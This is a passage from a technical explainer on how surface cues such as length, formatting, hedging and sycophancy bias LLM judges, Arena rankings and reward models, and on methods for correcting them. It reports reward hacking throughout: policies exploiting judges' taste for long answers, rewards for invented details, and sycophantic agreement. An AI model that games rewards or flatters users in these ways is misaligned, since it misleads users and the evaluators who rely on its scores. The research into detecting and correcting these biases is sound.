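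Altering the answers gives more direct evidence. When the researchers changed one important fact in each of a model's answers, the model's score fell by 13%. When they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers sarcastically, the score fell by 96%. The two changes aren't equally severe, because the factual edit might affect one item in a long list of advice, while the sarcasm was meant to annoy the reader throughout. Still, 13% is a small penalty for a serious mistake in every answer.

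Feuer and colleagues studied only one judge-based benchmark closely and warn against assuming that all others behave the same way.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues try to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, they fit the regression

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

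The θ terms are the models' general strengths. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ_m is the effect of length on model m's chance of winning. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. In that term, d_x is the prompt's difficulty, and the ψ terms measure how much that difficulty affects each model.

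The regression estimates φ_m from the contrast between prompts on which m wrote much more than the baseline and prompts on which it didn't. The correction then sets the length term to zero and averages what remains:

corrected win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

In the example with X and Y, suppose φ is 0.53 and X's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.53 × 0.76, or about 0.40, which produces the 60% win rate. Without that term, the predicted win rate is 50%.

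On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the ranks of many models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, knowingly or not, exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

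Controlling for response length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation suggests that the GPT-4 judge overrated length by more than people did. It does not prove that the corrected score measures quality alone, because length affects human votes too.

The estimate is least reliable for a model whose answers are never close to the baseline's in length, because it then depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty on large values of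 φ_m reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

### Style control on the Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, began correcting its human votes in August 2024. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, each model has a strength β, and the difference between two strengths gives the chance that one model's answer wins. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style terms:

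P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, the raw feature is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a 20-token gap count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The fitted β and γ are the values that make the recorded votes most probable, and the models are then ranked by β alone.

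With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

AlpacaEval's correction gives each model its own length coefficient, while the Arena applies the same γ values to all models. Sharing the values makes the estimates steadier, because every vote contributes to them, but it assumes that voters respond to extra length in the same way whichever model wrote it. If one model pads its answers and another adds useful detail, the correction lowers both scores by the same amount for the same difference in length.

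#### How Arena applies it in 2026

Arena still uses this method. Its *FAQ* describes the rankings as Bradley-Terry estimates with additional features for style control, and the company has published the code. The set of features has grown since 2024. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models were more expressive, so they added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

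The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company set its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry estimates in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from private chats, one in ten of which it had been turning into contests between two models. The additional votes narrowed the confidence intervals but introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. Without these features, the scores would have been slightly wrong despite their narrower intervals.

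Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent makes. These measures can be distorted too. Until September, the steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit.

### What the regressions cannot separate

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. If voters like emojis and the regression includes only length and formatting, a model that uses many emojis gets a higher β, which looks like higher quality. Anyone tuning a model for the leaderboard would have a reason to look for cues that Arena doesn't yet control for.

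Correcting for length can also make the opposite mistake and remove real quality. Suppose that voters don't care about length in itself, but that X's longer answers win 60% of the time because they contain more useful facts. The votes and lengths could be the same as in the example where the judge merely likes long answers. The regression would then estimate the same length coefficient and cut X's win rate to 50%, but this time the cut would remove all of X's real advantage instead of an error. Collecting more votes can't show which case applies, because both would produce the same votes.

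Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing their analysis as observational and noting that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Arena gives the same caveat about its sentiment control, since a positive tone may go with better answers. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that users want to compare models at equal length.

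A leaderboard could show voters counterfactual pairs like those used to test preference models, with the same answer padded and unpadded. Their choices would give a length coefficient that excludes the effect of extra facts. The leaderboard could then subtract that coefficient and leave the rest of the length effect in place. Until someone does this, the controlled and uncontrolled rankings are best read together. A model that leads in both probably deserves its place, while one that leads only in the uncontrolled ranking may do so because of style, useful detail or both.

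### The Llama 4 dispute

A developer can also tune a model for the voters. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it gave an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this was better than GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score came from a version of Maverick that developers couldn't download. Meta had called it an "experimental chat version" in the announcement and labelled it as optimised for conversation.

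In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the Arena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way the Arena expects developers to. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests for public review, promised to test the downloadable version and updated its rules.

Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes Meta as replying that it experiments with many versions and that this was a chat-optimised one "that also performs well on LM Arena". Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, rejected wider allegations of cheating on benchmarks as "simply not true". Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, and according to Heise the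 rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

The Decoder reported that the downloadable Maverick entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, but cautioned that the gaps between scores were often marginal. Arena scores use the chess rating scale, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests, so a modest difference in score can span many places. The released model did reasonably well on an index that combines many benchmarks, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release.

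Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but their votes didn't measure the model that Meta released. Because Meta has not explained how it tuned the experimental version, we can't tell how much of its appeal came from surface cues and how much from better conversation.

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score listed before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one.

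Developers may still test several variants privately and release whichever scores highest, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. If ten variants are equally good, the highest measured score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Arena counters this by marking such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes correct the error from selecting a score that was high by chance, but they don't remove any advantage from having picked the variant whose style voters like best.

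Critics have also argued that private testing favours large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the figures in one such critique, including its claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena puts the share at 40.9%.

Benchmarks that use an LLM judge are open to cruder exploitation, and answers without any real content have scored well on some of them.

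### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human verdicts can correct a judge's average without anyone having to identify the cues behind its errors. Suppose the judge compares X and Y on N prompts. On n further prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both the judge and a panel of people give verdicts. Write f = 1 if the judge prefers X's answer and f = 0 if not, and define h in the same way for the human majority. The corrected win rate is

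(average of f over the N prompts) + (average of h − f over the n prompts)

Suppose the judge gives X a 60% win rate on 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, which people also labelled, the judge gives X 61% and people give X 51%. The judge overestimates X's win rate by ten points on the labelled prompts, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 10, or 50%. Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. On average, it gives the win rate that people would have produced on all the prompts, however biased the judge is.

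Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(h − f)/n

In the example, suppose only the judge favours X on 15% of prompts and only the people favour X on 5%, so they disagree on 20%. The margin of error is then about 4.4 percentage points. The 400 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.9, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add very little. If the disagreement rose to 30% with the same ten-point bias, the margin would be 5.4, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

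A weight λ prevents that:

λ · (average of f over the N prompts) + (average of h − λf over the n prompts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human verdicts. When N is much larger than n, the best value is close to Cov(h, f)/Var(f). That is about 0.6 in the example with 20% disagreement, and it reduces the margin to 3.9 points. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels can be worth no more than

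n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between h and f. Here ρ is 0.61, so the 400 labels are worth at most about 640. A judge that agrees with people four times out of five saves some labelling, but far less than its thousands of cheap verdicts might suggest.

A corrected win rate still estimates human preference. If people slightly favour flattery or fall for a persuasive wrong answer, the corrected rate includes those errors.

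The labelled prompts must be a random sample of the ones that matter. Each new model needs its own labels, because a judge's bias depends on how the model writes. A correction measured before a model trains on the judge's verdicts may be badly out of date afterwards. Reporting results by subject also requires more labels, because 400 labels spread over ten subjects leave 40 for each, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

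The correction also does not change individual verdicts. It can fix a win rate, but training requires a reward for each answer, and those rewards still contain the judge's errors.

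## Removing known biases from reward models

To correct individual rewards, developers have to change the reward model itself or adjust the scores it gives. Suppose an answer's reward is

r(y) = q(y) + b · g(y)

where q(y) is the model's estimate of the answer's substance, g(y) is 1 if the answer has a spurious cue and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the bonus for the cue. A repair should bring b to zero and leave q alone. It can fail by leaving part of the bonus in place, by pushing b below zero, or by damaging q. Developers can try to reach zero through the training data, the training objective, the finished score or the network's activations.

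### Training pairs that count against a cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their four reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the cue, and had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer. In a new pair for jargon, for example, a good plain answer is preferred to a worse one full of technical terms. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue, and for the structure and jargon cues they added some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. They then trained each reward model a little further on this data.

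Averaged over the five cues, the miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, the general test of reward models that preceded RewardBench 2, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With about 100 pairs per cue, each of these rises, like the small fall for length, could be due to chance.

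The pattern across cues is still informative, because a flat penalty would produce something very like it. Suppose the extra training makes a model switch from the version with the cue to the version without it in a share d of the pairs, regardless of what people think of those pairs. If people prefer the version with the cue in a share h of pairs, then

change in miscalibration = d · (2h − 1)

Each switch removes a disagreement if people prefer the version without the cue, and creates one if they prefer the version with it.

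| Cue | Fall in skew (points) | Human skew | Change in miscalibration expected from blind switching | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 25.8 | 20.9% | −15.0 | −17.0 |
| Length | 15.2 | 33.7% | −5.0 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | 7.9 | about 50% | about 0 | +3.8 |
| Structure | 10.0 | about 90% | about +8 | +4.7 |

All four measured changes are within four points of the blind prediction. The training seems to have taught the reward models to choose responses with each cue less often, but it seems to have taught them little about when people like the cue.

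Training on the new pairs can push a reward model past ignoring the cue to penalizing it, because the cue is always in the rejected answer. If the chosen answer is better in substance by 1 and the model gives the cue a reward of b, the loss on such a pair is −ln σ(1 − b). The loss falls from 0.31 at b = 0 to 0.13 at b = −1 and keeps falling as b decreases. Adding an equal number of pairs with the cue in the chosen answer would move the minimum back to b = 0, as would labeling two answers that differ only in the cue as a tie.

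Penalties for several cues can be combined. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together, the skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above people's. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used pairs that change an answer's length but keep its meaning, and added pairs that keep the length but make the content worse. A reward model can't fit the added pairs by penalising length, so it has to use the content. Their retrained model matched 49.3% of Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, up from 24.9%.

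That is a large improvement, but 49.3% is about what guessing would achieve. The study's reward models, which had only 3 billion parameters, all scored close to 50% on RewardBench too. If a weak reward model relies mainly on length, removing the length bias may leave it with very little to judge by.

### Pairs that don't require naming the cue

Counterfactual pairs can only be written for cues that someone has already noticed. *RRM* (2024) avoids this limitation by adding comparisons between answers to a prompt and random answers to other prompts. The random answers can be just as long, tidy and confident, so these features don't help predict the label in the added comparisons, and the reward model has to rely on whether the answer fits the prompt.

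*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found RRM's approach effective. The paper's own method, adding adversarial examples to the training data, made reward models harder to hack and improved the policies trained on them.

Fitting the prompt is a low standard, however, because most pairs that a reward model judges consist of two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Crome that combines irrelevant prompts with finer comparisons. A language model lists the qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy or conciseness, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The better version becomes the preferred answer.

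These rewrites can introduce surface cues. In one of the paper's examples, about the causes of global warming, the more accurate version also adds explanations, which make it longer. A reward model trained on that pair alone could learn to reward the extra words. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labels them as ties. For instance, two summaries of the themes in a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about two standards for connecting computer equipment. Neither summary answers the question, so the reward model should not prefer one for being longer.

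The training loss has one term for each kind of pair:

L = −Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ Σ ½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

Δ is the difference in reward between two tied answers, and λ is the weight of the ties, which the experiments set to 1. The second term is smallest when Δ = 0. (The paper prints it with the opposite sign, which would drive the two scores apart and contradicts the paper's own description.)

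Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, using Gemma 2 9B as the base, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Model that compares two answers directly | Model that scores one answer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| With RRM's pairs | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| With Crome's pairs | 87.8% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM came largely from safety questions. On the harder chat questions, the conventional reward model scored 3.3 points lower with Crome than with RRM. Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrases and odd punctuation, but lost by 31.1 points on edits that appended code.

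The ties contribute less to Crome's advantage than the rewrites do. Srivastava and colleagues compared five versions of the method, including one without ties. Even the weakest beat RRM by 3.3 points, and the full method beat it by 5.4. A reward model might also satisfy the ties by ignoring style only when an answer is off topic, while still rewarding style when the answer is on topic.

On RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, Crome chose correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for ordinary training. This is good evidence that Crome reduces the preference for long answers, but the test can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

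Crome still depends on a language model to list the qualities that make a response good. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the listed qualities with surface features such as emojis, length and formatting, performance on RewardBench fell significantly. A subtler mistake, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, would teach the reward model a new bias.

### Curating the original comparisons

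Developers can also improve the comparisons they already have. Careful annotators can correct a preference for the wrong response without knowing which cue caused it. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people verified some of the preferences, and language models guided by those examples labelled far more. The resulting Skywork-V2-8B scores 89.4% on RewardBench 2 and agrees with mistaken users about half as often as the older OpenAssistant model.

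Yet this model also rewarded invented details and triple spaces, and Fein and colleagues link its penalty for padding to the curation. Curation can overcorrect in the same way as counterfactual augmentation. If curators remove undeserved wins by long answers but miss undeserved wins by short ones, the remaining labels favour short answers.

### A separate output for length

Another option is to change the training objective. The best-known example is ODIN, introduced by Lichang Chen and colleagues in 2024, which gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. The outputs are trained to predict the preference labels together, while the objective pushes the length output to correlate with response length and the quality output to be independent of it. The policy is then trained on the quality output alone.

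Length and substance are correlated in ordinary data, which makes it difficult to separate their effects on reward. If thorough answers are usually longer, a reward model whose output is uncorrelated with length must reward thoroughness less.

Later tests suggest that removing length bias from a reward model can also make answers worse. Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on preferences from several reward models, then evaluated it on AlpacaEval. Using ODIN instead of an ordinary reward model nearly halved the length of the answers, but the win rate fell from 77.7% to 38.5%. The length-controlled win rate also fell, from 52.4% to 41.5%, so shorter answers alone probably don't explain the drop.

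Kim and colleagues found much the same with PPO. Their policy trained on ODIN wrote answers half as long as before reinforcement learning, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 17.0% to 12.2%. Neither study is a perfect test, because both presented a rival method and Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on their weak 3-billion-parameter base model. Still, in both studies ODIN shortened answers and made them considerably worse.

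### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They treat each reward as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. From a batch of scored answers, they estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it:

corrected reward = r(y) − r̂(|y|)

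Here |y| is the answer's length in characters, and r̂ is a smooth curve through the batch's rewards. The method estimates the curve at a given length by fitting a straight line to the rewards of answers of similar length, with the most weight on the closest ones. It then refits the curve several times, giving less weight to outliers.

Suppose an answer of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 800 characters scores 2.5. If answers of those lengths average 2.4 and 1.6, subtracting the averages gives corrected rewards of 0.6 and 0.9, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The method needs no labels or retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

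Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A flat penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points but left the correlation at 0.21. Reward scales differ between models, so the same penalty can be negligible for one model and excessive for another.

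Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. With one of their reward models, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.4%, compared with 41.8% using the original rewards. The flat penalty achieved 50.0%.

The correction assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Like AlpacaEval's length control, it removes deserved credit when longer answers are better. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the curve when the assumption fails, but a developer would have to know how much of the length effect reflects better answers.

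The method could also make a newer reward model, such as the Allen Institute's, penalize padding more heavily. That model already gives padded answers lower rewards, even though its rewards rise with length on ordinary answers.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues look inside the reward model for the cue. In most reward models, the last step multiplies a list of activations h by a fixed list of weights w and adds up the results, so r = w · h. To find the direction that represents padding, the researchers averaged the activations for padded correct solutions, subtracted the average for ordinary correct solutions, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replace each h with

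h′ = h − α(p · h)p

At α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p. The reward changes by −α(p · h)(w · p).

Suppose p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. If w · p is 0.2, the direction adds 0.6 to the long answer's reward and 0.2 to the short one's, so the long answer gains an advantage of 0.4 from length alone. If w · p is −0.2, the long answer has a disadvantage of 0.4 instead. Removing the direction eliminates the difference in both cases, so the same procedure can correct an old reward model that rewards padding and a new one that penalises it.

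The results largely support this. The table shows how much more often each reward model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. This difference would be zero for an unbiased model.

| Reward model | Effect of padding before (points) | Effect of padding after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | −11.8 | −3.0 |
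| Skywork-V2 (Qwen, 8B) | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The direction came from school mathematics but also worked on the varied prompts in RewardBench 2, where the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The Allen Institute model's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, as expected if the repair weakens a penalty on long answers.

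Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The DeBERTa model, which was already close to guessing, fell from 26.4% to 24.2%, and the Allen Institute's model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is a lenient standard because about five points separated the five best models on the leaderboard.

The repair worked even better on hedging than on length. Before it, adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, no model lost more than 1.8 points. On school mathematics, Skywork-V2-8B picked a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one 68.1% of the time, up from 26.5%.

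Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In one test, the researchers removed the directions associated with labels of low, medium and high confidence. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.182 to 0.386 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork-V2-8B. Removing the directions at half strength left Skywork-V2-8B's correlation almost unchanged at 0.353. The model's preference for confident labels was evidently partly justified, and full removal discarded the justified part too.

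#### Why agreement resists this repair

The method failed on sycophancy because it made the model less likely to accept correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Fein and colleagues removed a direction that separates answers agreeing with the user's suggestion from answers that disagree. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then accepted wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%.

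On school mathematics, the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

Useful and harmful agreement both repeat what the user proposed. They differ in whether the user is right, which the agreement direction doesn't indicate. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two, and the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Shapira and colleagues' minimal agreement penalty avoids this problem only because it applies to prompts where the developer already knows the user is wrong.

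### Editing the reward weights

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change the weights w instead of the activations:

w′ = w − αPw

P is a matrix that picks out the part of w lying along a chosen set of directions. Since w′ · h = w · (h − αPh), replacing w with w′ gives exactly the same rewards as keeping w and subtracting αPh from h. HARVE and the method of Fein and colleagues would be equivalent if they used the same directions and the same α, but they find the directions differently and use different values of α.

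HARVE starts with matched pairs of a good answer and a flawed one of about the same length and structure. It keeps only the pairs in which the reward model scores the flawed answer higher, then averages the differences in activations between the two answers for each type of flaw. This aims the edit at what the model mistakenly rewards, but it requires knowing which answer is flawed.

The pairs come from a new benchmark with 13 types of flaw, such as fake authority, missing steps in an argument and missing caveats. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, a language model added the flaws and law students checked the results. One 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the good answer higher in only 21.4% of the pairs whose flawed answer was missing caveats.

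Liu and colleagues edited eight reward models, removing from each the directions for the three or four types of professional flaw it handled worst. Accuracy on those types rose by 15 to 36 points. The average gain calculated from the per-model results is 24.0 points, although the paper's text gives 21.1. Fine-tuning on the same examples helped less in every case. After the edit, three of the eight models became less accurate on the other types of flaw, by up to 1.9 points.

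The chosen values of α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edit reversed the reward model's sensitivity to the targeted direction instead of just removing it. After the edit, the sensitivity is 1 − α times what it was. At α = 1.25, a former bonus of 0.4 becomes a penalty of 0.1, and at α = 2.50 it becomes a penalty of 0.6. Such a penalty improves accuracy on the benchmark because the flawed answer is always the one to reject. It might also lower the reward for a good answer that shares some of the same features, such as one that cites a genuine authority.

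Seven of the eight models also improved on the hard level of RM-Bench, one by 20.65 points. This evidence is not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α. They did not train a policy on any of the edited reward models.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Labels needed | Must someone name the cue? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | Existing preferences | Yes | Penalises the cue even where people like it |
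| RRM | Existing preferences | No | Overlooks cues that matter only between relevant answers |
| Crome | Existing preferences, plus a language model's judgments of quality | No | Adopts the language model's mistakes about quality |
| Curation | Many new or checked preferences | No | Tilts the data the other way |
| ODIN | Existing preferences | Yes | Discards substance that goes with length |
| Length calibration | None | Yes, and it must be measurable | Discards substance that goes with length |
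| Removing a direction | Examples with and without the cue | Yes | Discards useful information along the same direction |
| HARVE | Pairs with a known flawed answer | Yes, as a type of flaw | Turns a bonus into a penalty |

Removing a direction from the reward model's activations, when they are accessible, is the most promising way to correct a bias involving padding or hedging. It needs few examples, works whether the model favors or penalizes the feature, and has a natural stopping point at α = 1. Length calibration is the fallback when only the scores are available. It is safest when counterfactual pairs have shown that the reward model overrates padding.

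RRM and Crome make more sense when developers suspect biases they can't yet name, although both require retraining the reward model. None of these methods handles sycophancy well, because correcting it requires a reward model that can detect whether the user is right.

Developers should test any fix with the spurious cue on the better answer as well as on the worse one. If they test only with the cue on the worse answer, a reward model that now wrongly penalizes the cue can appear to be fixed.

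## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Reward models usually have several biases, and developers often repair them one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can backfire. Surface cues are correlated, so changing the reward for one also changes how much a trained policy uses the others. For example, a repair that shortens answers might make them overconfident.

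### An example with length and confidence

Language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add caveats and alternatives. Suppose that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4 among the starting model's answers. Measure both in standard deviations, and suppose that the reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of length and by 0.3 for each unit of confidence. If the two cues are jointly normal, optimal training with KL weight β shifts their averages by

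length: (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3) / β

confidence: (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5) / β

The first term in each line comes from the cue's own bonus and the second from the other cue's bonus. At β = 0.5, answers become 0.76 units longer and 0.2 units more confident.

Without the length bonus, the shift in confidence is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. This is three times as large as before, although the bonus for confidence is the same. The length bonus had kept confidence down by favouring long answers, which tend to hedge. Replacing it with an equally large length penalty would raise the shift to 1.0.

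If longer answers were instead more confident, removing the length bonus would also make answers less confident. Some cues do seem to increase together. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other.

They analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. In this data, however, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsements in this setting. Whether correcting one bias weakens or strengthens another depends on the answers the policy would otherwise write.

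### Training with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model. They trained the policy on

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version with four random seeds, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. Then they tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the model also output the probability that its answer was right.

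| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

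The stronger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong and expressed slightly more confidence. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as one bias replacing another. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty further increases the reward for leaving hedges out.

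Overconfidence increased mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence accounts for the remaining 0.04. The researchers' explanation requires that the trained policy earned extra reward for expressing confidence, but they did not check whether it did.

#### Could shorter answers explain the lost accuracy?

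Brevity can lower accuracy if a model skips reasoning it needs. The TriviaQA test leaves limited room for this, because it asks for a best guess and a probability in a single reply. But a policy that has learned to be brief might still give an answer that is too short, such as a surname that fits several people, or leave out some working that the starting model would have included. Lamparth and colleagues report answer length only for UltraFeedback prompts, so their results don't show whether this happened on TriviaQA. MMLU can't be used to check either, because its one-letter answers can't be shortened.

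The runs with λ = 0 used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and their accuracy and confidence stayed close to the starting model's. This rules out ordinary training on this reward as the cause, but it doesn't show how the penalty caused the harm. The policy may have learned to sound sure or to answer too tersely, or it may have suffered from the large extra term in its reward.

The penalty was large. At λ = 8, it subtracted 8 units of reward for every 100 extra tokens, so a policy gained about as much by cutting 32 tokens as the 2.52 units this reward model gives for invented details. There was also little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, though cutting them off at 256 tokens during training may have limited their growth. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger of a strong penalty than about the danger of removing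 only the existing bias.

At λ = 4, the fall in accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for accuracy was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but it excluded the unpenalised result.

Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could ask the starting model to be equally brief and see whether its TriviaQA accuracy falls. They could also train a policy with both the length penalty and a correction for confidence, and if accuracy recovered, the result would support the substitution account.

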